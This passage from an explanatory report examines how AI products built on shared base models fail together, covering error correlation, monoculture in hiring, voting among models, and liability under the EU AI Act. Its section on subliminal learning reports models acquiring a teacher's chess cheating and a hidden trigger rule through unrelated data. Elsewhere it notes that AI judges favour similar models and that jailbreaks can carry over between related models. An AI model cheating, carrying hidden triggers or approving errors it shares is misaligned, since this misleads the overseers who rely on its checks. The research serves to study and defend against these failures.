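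Products can also fail together for reasons unrelated to a shared model. The robotaxis in Wuhan may have lost contact with the same servers, and CrowdStrike's customers all received the same bad file. Such failures are easy to notice because machines stop, whereas an error inherited from a base model usually looks like an ordinary answer. Inherited errors can also appear in products that share no server or update channel. A hybrid product that sends requests to a popular hosted model can fail in both ways.

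An inherited error also needs an input to trigger it. If assistants from two carmakers both misunderstand the same remark about stuffy air, they will usually fail on different days, because drivers make the remark on different days. They fail at the same time only if many cars receive the same input at once, which could happen with a new road sign or a phrase from the news.

### How correlation changes the worst day

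Suppose 1,000 products are built on one base model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing each day. On average, ten fail per day, whether or not the failures are correlated. Correlation changes how much the daily number varies around that average.

If n systems each fail with probability p, and every pair has correlation r, the variance of the number that fail is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

If n systems each failed independently with probability p, the number of failures would have a variance of np(1 − p). The rest of the variance comes from correlation between pairs of systems, since each system has n − 1 others that tend to fail when it does. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average number of failures.

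| Correlation (r) | Chance that a product fails if a particular other one has failed | Standard deviation of daily failures | Equivalent number of independent systems, for averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 70 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which looks negligible, more than triples the standard deviation.

A manufacturer needs more than r, the correlation between product failures, to work out how many products could fail on its worst day. If r is about 0.1, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven and 110 on the eleventh. With the same r, about nine products might fail on a normal day and all 1,000 on one day in a thousand. A support team that could handle 110 failures in a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000.

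The last column of the table matters when someone combines the answers of many systems. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel, but correlated errors cancel less. If the errors of any two systems have correlation r, averaging n systems is as precise as averaging n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent ones. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.1, averaging a million systems is as precise as averaging about ten independent ones.

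*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Llama 3.1 8B that bet on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2 per cent), and a market of 40 did no better either.

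Preference training, which steers a model towards answers people like, made the problem worse. It raised the correlation between copies of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.56 to 0.80. These copies were unaltered, so variants in different products should be less correlated.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can make ordinary decisions worse, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces. Monoculture is therefore not always the trade-off people often describe, in which ordinary decisions improve but occasional disasters are worse.

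In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and a ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. Each recruiter is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time.

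- If both firms use the algorithm, the first firm gets the best candidate 80 per cent of the time. The second firm always gets the middle one. The two hires are worth 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10 on average.
- If both use their own recruiters, they miss the best candidate only when both recruiters are wrong, which happens 9 per cent of the time. They hire the middle one when the recruiters agree, which is 58 per cent of the time. The two hires are worth 0.91 × 10 + 0.58 × 2 = 10.26.

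Separate recruiters do better because the second firm has a chance to pick up a good candidate whom the first one overlooked. But neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm, as the average value of its own hire shows:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. Both firms therefore use it and get 5.00 each, instead of the 5.13 they could have had. The loss is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than about 83 per cent of the time.

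Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated job markets with real CVs and 20 language models. Among the markets that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same model. They made the best hires when they used the latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy mattered more in that comparison.

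Applicants can also be turned down by every firm. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.3 per cent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If every firm used the same model and job description, 75 per cent would get none. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the right target isn't zero.

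This argument matters for products whose decisions compete, such as recruitment features in business software. It hardly applies to refrigerators, because one owner's refrigerator doesn't take anything from another's.

### Does a shared base model make outcomes more alike?

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if two systems each fail 10 per cent of people, independent failures would lead both to fail the same 1 per cent. If both fail the same 3 per cent, the ratio is 3.

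Shared training data generally raised the score. On credit and census records, models trained on the same people's records tended to fail the same individuals more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The two groups of models were almost equally accurate, so a company that checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference. Comparing racial groups in the census data also revealed little, because the extra failures fell on particular individuals and not on one group.

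Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a general vision model, and others learned from the photographs alone. To the researchers' surprise, the classifiers with no base model had the most similar failures. The researchers suspect that these had all learned the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training gave the others some protection.

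How the base model was adapted also mattered. Failures were more alike when the researchers left CLIP unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it than when they fine-tuned the whole model, and the same was true of RoBERTa, a language model. But a method that left 99.92 per cent of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged made failures about as alike as fine-tuning all of them did, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared failures.

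These were simple classification tasks with models much smaller than today's, so the numbers may not carry over to a car assistant. The finding about data probably matters more to manufacturers. The Mercedes-Benz team used a public dataset to teach its model to follow instructions, and a rival that starts from a different base model may well use the same dataset.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

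Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors are unrelated. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models | 349 | 42% | 13% |

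On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. Pairs of more accurate models made the same mistakes more often, even when the two models came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that uses every question but corrects for accuracy. It is

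(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81 per cent and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3 per cent, so chance agreement is about 81.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.52. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

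Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Shared mistakes can also distort safety tests. Manufacturers with hundreds of variants often need a model to judge the answers, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. In a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama got 51 per cent of answers right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 per cent. A judge from the same family as the product may approve the errors that the manufacturer is trying to find.

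### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Models may fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and Goel had used. Once they accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. This criticism is credible, partly because Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan worked on the original theory of monoculture.

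The same paper shows that this correction can hide blind spots the models share. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the calculation treats the question as hard and finds nothing unusual. When they used only OpenAI's models, the measured similarity almost vanished. It returned as they added models from other companies.

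A similar problem affects forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no source of information, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. For example, three people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

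The available data aren't enough to determine how much of the agreement comes from a shared origin. A manufacturer would get the same number of support calls whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. Switching to a different base model might help if fog confuses only the descendants of one model, but it won't help if fog confuses every vision model.

### What multiple-choice tests can't show

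Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare hundreds of models on thousands of identical questions and easily see when two models give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues used them partly because there is still no precise way to compare free text. The results are good evidence that models from different companies share some errors, but much weaker evidence about products.

Most of the models on these leaderboards are general models in the form their developers released. A product contains a compressed, fine-tuned variant with its own instructions and limits. If two carmakers cap seat heating in ordinary code, a mistake their models share may have no effect in either car.

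The 60 per cent on HELM is the chance that two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. That is also a different quantity from r in the formula for daily failures. Estimating r would require dated failure records from several manufacturers and the ancestry of each model.

A consumer group could still learn which errors the finished products share by buying five car assistants and giving each the same thousand commands. This test wouldn't show how often those errors happen on the same day, because that depends on what drivers say.

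### What descendants inherit

Compression leaves most of a model's errors in place. In the earlier example of Llama 2 70B, 87 per cent of the wrong answers remained after compression. Fine-tuning changes more of them, but mainly on the subject the new examples cover. A carmaker that fine-tunes a model on seat heating will probably correct the model's mistakes on that subject but leave many of its mistakes about medicine.

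Kim and colleagues report that when Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, and Llama 3.1 70B, the text-only model it is based on, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A car assistant like Mercedes-Benz's should have less in common with its base model, because the Mercedes-Benz team pruned and retrained the parameters that handle language, whereas a developer can add vision without changing them.

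Shared mistakes can be a sign of a relationship between models that no company has announced. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Comparing errors could be a useful check where a supplier hasn't stated a model's lineage, though a match doesn't prove common ancestry.

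Related models may also be vulnerable to the same misleading inputs. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* and list it among six ways groups of AI agents can fail. Their report advises organisations on what to look for but doesn't measure how often this kind of failure happens.

An open-weight base model makes this risk worse because an attacker can study it without alerting the manufacturers whose products are built on it. However, Kaya found that compression alone can change how well a model resists jailbreaks, so an attack that works on the base model may fail on a product. Defenders can study the base model too, and a single warning can help every manufacturer that knows which base model its product is built on.

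### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. Cloud's team told one model, the teacher, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more often than it had before the training.

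In that study, the preference passed between models with the same base, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The original explanation is that training on the teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If both started from the same parameters, this also changes behaviour unrelated to numbers.

Later work shows that a common base greatly strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small research models called Pythia and counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any control model did.

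| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| The same starting parameters, but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, but the same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences in either direction between Qwen and another family, OLMo.

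The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student named wolves in 9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50 per cent under the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13 to 20 per cent under other instructions. Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, and disappears when the whole model is trained. Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect by training a whole model, so that conclusion was too strong. Still, a manufacturer that tests a model under the wrong instructions could miss a trait that appears in the finished product.

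More serious traits than a love of owls can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues used a teacher that cheated at computer chess. A student trained only on numbers the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the original model. In another test, a student partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name.

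Manufacturers often train one model on examples generated by another, the teacher, and reading the examples can't rule out this kind of transfer. But a bad trait can transfer only if the teacher has it. A manufacturer has most reason to worry if the teacher is a fine-tuned model of uncertain origin that shares a base model with the product.

### How concentrated is the use of base models?

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, grew to more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Many of them descend from a few families. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), 69 per cent of the new derivatives uploaded in February 2026 came from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta's Llama accounted for 11 per cent and Google's Gemma for about 10. Two of that month's new derivatives picked at random had about a one in two chance of belonging to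 the same family.

By August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The lead tends to reinforce itself because more derivatives attract more users, according to Fortune (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models that developers had derived from a base model in two or more rounds.

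These figures probably overstate how many derivatives share an exact base model, because Qwen includes models of many sizes and generations. Many of the uploads are compressed copies or experiments that will never reach a product. The counts also leave out private use, so a carmaker's variant of Phi-3 doesn't appear in them.

Products may be most likely to share a base model when their developers don't choose one. Apple builds a language model into its operating systems, and all apps that use it on the same system version rely on the same model. A fault in that model could affect unrelated apps, such as a recipe app and a banking app, at the same time.

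## Would using different models make failures more independent?

A bank that doesn't want to rely only on the model built into its customers' phones could check that model's answers with one from another company. This is redundancy, which means using more than one system for the same job so that one can make up for another's failures. Redundancy helps less the more often the systems fail at the same time.

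### Common causes

Suppose two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same use once in a million uses (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). Now suppose a tenth of each system's failures have a common cause, such as dirt on a camera lens they share. That cause alone makes both fail together once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

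Improving either system separately then achieves very little. If engineers removed every failure the two systems don't share, the pair would still fail once in 10,000 uses. Adding a third system behind the same lens wouldn't help either.

A disagreement between two systems also doesn't show which one is right, so the product needs a rule for that case, usually to enter its fallback state. With three systems, the product can use a majority vote.

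Independence is hard to prove. To be 95 per cent sure that two models fail together no more than once in a million uses, a manufacturer needs about three million uses without a joint failure. A fleet of a million door locks reaches that number in a few hours, but only after customers have bought them, and nobody checks most of the decisions. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

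### Programs written separately

Software engineers have been trying to make failures independent since 1978, when two of them proposed N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

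The students had not copied from one another. The usual explanation for their shared failures is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose a program never fails on 90 per cent of inputs and fails on 1 per cent of the other, harder inputs, so that it fails once in 1,000 uses overall. Two such programs, written separately, both fail on one in 10,000 of the hard inputs, or one in 100,000 of all inputs. That is ten times as often as their overall failure rates suggest.

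Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. The agents wrote 69 programs using combinations of five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the same entry test. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

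Most of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. The specification requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Using different programming languages did not eliminate shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

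Voting still improved the average:

| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs (48) | Votes of three (17,296) |
|---|---|---|
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful, but the average overstates its benefit. More than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in any vote could overrule. The 5,452 three-program votes that ever failed did so about 416 times each, roughly as often as a typical faulty program did alone. Voting removed the unusual mistakes but barely reduced the common one. A manufacturer that could run a million tests with known answers could simply choose one of the 27 programs that never failed.

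The experiment covers a single specification, and the models' training data overlap. Its results are a warning about AI-written programs, but the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

### Voting among models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 programming contest problems. They calculated how much a vote would gain if the programs failed independently, then how much of that gain the vote delivered.

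| Votes of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All in the same language | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% |

Rewording the instructions made little difference. Voting raised average reliability from 88 per cent to 90 per cent with three programs and 91 per cent with five. The best pair of models reached 97 per cent, but GPT-OSS, one of the two, reached 98 per cent alone.

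Programs can also look more different than they are. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, they found 16 patterns of failure among 34 programs, most of which had the same underlying mistake. However, their calculation treats a program's tests as equally difficult, so some of the shortfall may come from hard tests rather than from similar models.

The evidence outside programming is similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting could not identify which models were right.

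This comparison is a little unfair to voting, because votes from the weakest models, which scored below 0.6, counted as much as votes from the strongest. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above the average model. Voting therefore offers some protection to a buyer who doesn't know which model is best, though a buyer with a few hundred good test questions can find out. Some shared errors may also come from bad questions. Of the ten hardest questions, two required a document the models didn't have, and one had a contradictory answer option.

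### The limit on any combination

A system that must choose one of its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2 per cent, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could score above 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent.

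Measuring how often pairs of models fail together doesn't reveal this limit. In both cases of the invented example below, three models answer four yes-or-no questions, each model is wrong on two, and each pair is wrong together on one.

| Question | Case 1: models that are wrong | Case 2: models that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

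In case 1, a majority vote gets three questions right, and even a perfect selector could do no better. In case 2, the vote gets only one right, while a perfect selector would get all four. A manufacturer therefore has to test the whole combination with the voting rule it intends to use.

In practice, voting often did worse than using the best model alone. Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 of the models on a hard set of questions, and the vote scored an average of 10 points less than the group's best member. The two weaker models often outvoted the strongest. When the models were about equally good, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Diversity seems to help only slightly, and only among models of similar quality.

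The question format also affects how often models fail together. When models had to answer 79 science questions in their own words, all of them failed on the same ten. With multiple choice, they almost never all missed the same question, probably because at least one model usually guesses correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often a group of car assistants would fail together. These counts are small, though, and the true rate for the mathematics questions could plausibly be between 3 and 8 per cent.

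A product that can decline to answer could also require two models to agree. For example, a lock could open only if both models recognise the face, and require a key otherwise. This should reduce wrongful openings, even if the models share many errors, but it increases wrongful refusals. If each model refuses 1 per cent of residents, the pair could refuse up to 2 per cent.

A hybrid product may already have two models, one on the device and one on a server, so the server model could check the device model's answers. But if the developer trained the small model on the large one's answers, the two may share many mistakes. The check is also unavailable when the connection fails.

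### Can developers train models to fail separately?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can yield several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They show mathematically, without experiments, that the answer depends on why the models fail.

Some errors come from chance during training, such as the random numbers a program starts with, so training again with new random numbers can produce a model that correctly handles a case the first one got wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for most training samples, the chance that all the models fail on a case shrinks exponentially with the number of models if the training method meets two conditions. It must be reasonably accurate on that case, and with the random numbers fixed, it must usually lead to the same prediction after training on a different sample.

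Other errors come from gaps in the data, and retraining on the same data can't fill them. Suppose one person in 1,000 has an unusual facial feature, and a developer trains several models on the same 1,000 random faces. The chance that the sample includes nobody with the feature is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. If it includes nobody, all the models may fail on people with the feature. With 5,000 faces, the chance of missing them falls below 1 per cent.

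One solution is to collect more data. Another is to train each model on a different part of the data, which makes each model less accurate but their errors more independent. Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical than their own retraining method, which needs a lot of data to meet its second condition.

Using different models may not make failures more independent if the models share a base model. Suppose one base model in ten makes every model fine-tuned from it fail on a certain input, while the other nine cause no failures. The probability that two products both fail on that input is 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if their base models are chosen independently, but 10 per cent if they share one, however differently their manufacturers fine-tune it.

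### Finding errors that two models share

When one model checks another, an error that they share looks like confirmation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, both accept a false claim with probability

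p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3. Both will then accept the same false claim 8.8 per cent of the time. Lowering r to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2 per cent, while keeping r at 0.3 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.1 per cent. Making the models more accurate can therefore prevent more shared failures than making them more different.

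In tests on 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but hardly changed the number of shared errors. The researchers used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's judgement from its internal signals. With one kind of probe, shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims, and with another they rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a manufacturer would do better to test the pair it plans to use than to rely on the models coming from different suppliers.

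Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models two contradictory claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A refrigerator's maker could run the same test with "this chicken is fresh" and "this chicken is spoiled". The test gives only a minimum number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, such as when they call spoiled chicken fresh and deny that it is spoiled.

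The researchers trained a detector on the models' internal signals to find the hidden errors. It scored 0.82 on the kind of data used to train it but only about 0.65 on new data (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A probe trained only to recognise true claims scored higher than the detector on familiar data, which is further evidence for prioritising accuracy over diversity. A manufacturer usually can't use probes on a hosted model, because it sees only the answers, but it can still test the model with contradictory claims. All these tests used fixed lists of claims, and models may share more errors when one checks text the other wrote.

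### What diversity costs

Writing extra versions used to be the main expense. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made programs much cheaper to create. But extra versions still have to be maintained. In the earlier example of 600 configurations, each additional base model adds up to 200 more to test. It also needs its own security patches and people who understand it. Running two models on every device also takes more memory and energy.

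Using one model everywhere makes faults easier to repair, because correcting that model can fix every product that uses it. A company with four models has to find out which ones have the fault and correct each of them. If this extra work means that every model gets less testing, using different models can make the products less reliable overall.

A manufacturer can avoid the extra memory by putting different models in different devices. Suppose it has a million locks, and each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that disables every lock running it.

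| | One model | Two models, half the locks each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing all the locks in a year | 1% | 0.01% if independent, about 0.1% if a tenth of faults are common |
| Chance of losing at least half | 1% | About 2% |
| Average number of locks lost per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The average loss stays the same, and serious incidents become twice as common but half as large. This trade-off is worthwhile where harm grows faster than the number of failed devices, as when robotaxis block one another or a support line is understaffed, but not for refrigerators, whose owners can each wait for a repair. Using two models may also help burglars, who can study both and look for houses with the weaker one.

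### Backups that don't need a second model

Hiring another company to check a product may not produce an independent check, because two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets can still license the same model or use models trained on the same public data (Ghanem, 2026, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*). Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by planting known faults. If the checker misses 30 per cent of the builder's own mistakes but 10 per cent of comparable mistakes from elsewhere, the ratio of the two rates is 3. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

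Fixed rules, such as a carmaker's limits on cabin temperature, and mathematical proofs do not share a trained model's blind spots, at least for the faults they cover. But someone has to write the rules, and if a limit is wrong, every device that uses it will enforce the same mistake.

The main remedies deal with different common causes:

| Remedy | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
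|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Hard inputs, overlapping training data, a dirty lens |
| A simple safeguard without AI | Any model error that crosses a fixed limit | Wrong actions within the limit, or a wrong limit |
| A different kind of sensor | Glare, dirt or a misleading pattern in front of a camera | Faulty software that combines the readings |
| Staggered updates | A bad update that reaches the main system and its backup together | Faults that both already have |
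| A cap on one model's share | The loss of a whole service at once | More frequent partial failures |

For a car, a different sensor with a simple controller is usually better than a second vision model. Two models that use the same camera can both miss a lorry in low sun. Radar measures distance without the camera, and the controller can act on that distance without recognising the lorry. At 30 metres a second, a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so the controller can start braking when the gap approaches that length. The controller still needs careful testing, because braking hard for a harmless metal sign could cause a crash. The carmaker should also avoid updating the controller and the main model on the same day. For the voice assistant, limits in ordinary code are enough.

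Most household appliances don't justify a second model. An oven needs a cut-out that disconnects the heating when it gets too hot, and a lock needs a keyhole or a code. These backups cost little and work even when the server is down. Food recognition is harder to back up, because no cheap device can detect whether chicken is safe. The manufacturer can show the use-by date if the owner has entered it, and keep the refrigerator from labeling anything safe to eat.

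The case for using several models is strongest in payment systems. If one fraud-detection model wrongly rejects every card from one bank, thousands of people may be unable to buy food or fuel. The operator can cap each model's share of payments, but if one fails, the others need enough spare capacity to take over. With two models at 50 per cent each, either must be able to double its load, while with four at 25 per cent, each of the remaining three needs to handle only a third more. Simple rules can cover the time before the switch, for example by approving small payments up to a daily limit and holding large ones for a person to review. A bank can set its own cap, but it can't see which models other banks use, so a cap across the whole market would need a regulator or the payment network to collect that information.

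## Who is responsible when the model maker, manufacturer and operator are different firms?

A shopper usually can't see whose model is inside a product, and several firms may have worked on the product. If it hurts someone, the law has to settle which firms should have prevented the harm and which must pay.

### An invented case

Suppose a woman in Germany asks the talking kitchen assistant on her worktop how to clear a smelly drain. It tells her to pour in bleach and then vinegar. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, and she spends two nights in hospital. Four firms had a part in the device:

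- An American company, the base maker, published an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters.
- A Dutch supplier with 30 employees fine-tuned the model on recipes and household tips, and sells the result to five brands.
- A factory in Vietnam built the device and installed the supplier's model.
- A German retailer imported the device, sold it under its own name and runs the update channel.

Two months before the accident, another brand had complained to the supplier about the same advice. The supplier corrected its newest version but told none of its other customers.

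| Firm | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Base maker | Small models often get safety questions wrong | Publish a warning or a better model |
| Supplier | The exact fault | Tell the retailer and send it the corrected model |
| Factory | Nothing | Very little once the device had shipped |
| Retailer | Nothing, because it had not tested for dangerous advice | Update every connected device within days |

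The supplier knew about the fault but couldn't reach the devices, while the retailer could reach them but didn't know that it needed to.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose model becomes part of a system when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.

The base maker is the provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's guidelines normally put a language model in this class if its training took more than 10^23 operations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With 4 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, training this model took about 3.6 × 10^23 operations. A model of the same size trained on fewer than about 4 trillion tokens would fall below the threshold.

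The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, tell the firms that build on them about their abilities and limits, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, so the provider of such a model doesn't have to explain its limits to a firm that builds it into a product. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

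Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. The supplier fine-tuned the model on 50 million tokens, which took about 1/300,000 of the original compute. Even the 15 billion tokens that the Mercedes-Benz team used to restore its pruned model's performance would take only a thousandth of the original compute here.

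Below that threshold, perhaps nobody has to update the model's documentation, although fine-tuning can introduce new biases and risks. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that responsibility stays with the original provider, which may not know about the change. Orrick sees an exception if the modifier sells the model under its own name.

The retailer is the provider of the finished system because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* includes a company that has a system developed and then markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under their own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use, as Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* shows. The woman in the kitchen is therefore not a deployer, and there is no other deployer in her home. A café that bought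 the same device would be a deployer.

For an ordinary talking device, the retailer's main duty under the Act is to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. The heavier duties, such as risk management, testing and logging, apply only to high-risk systems. AI inside a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product belongs to a listed class that needs an outside assessment.

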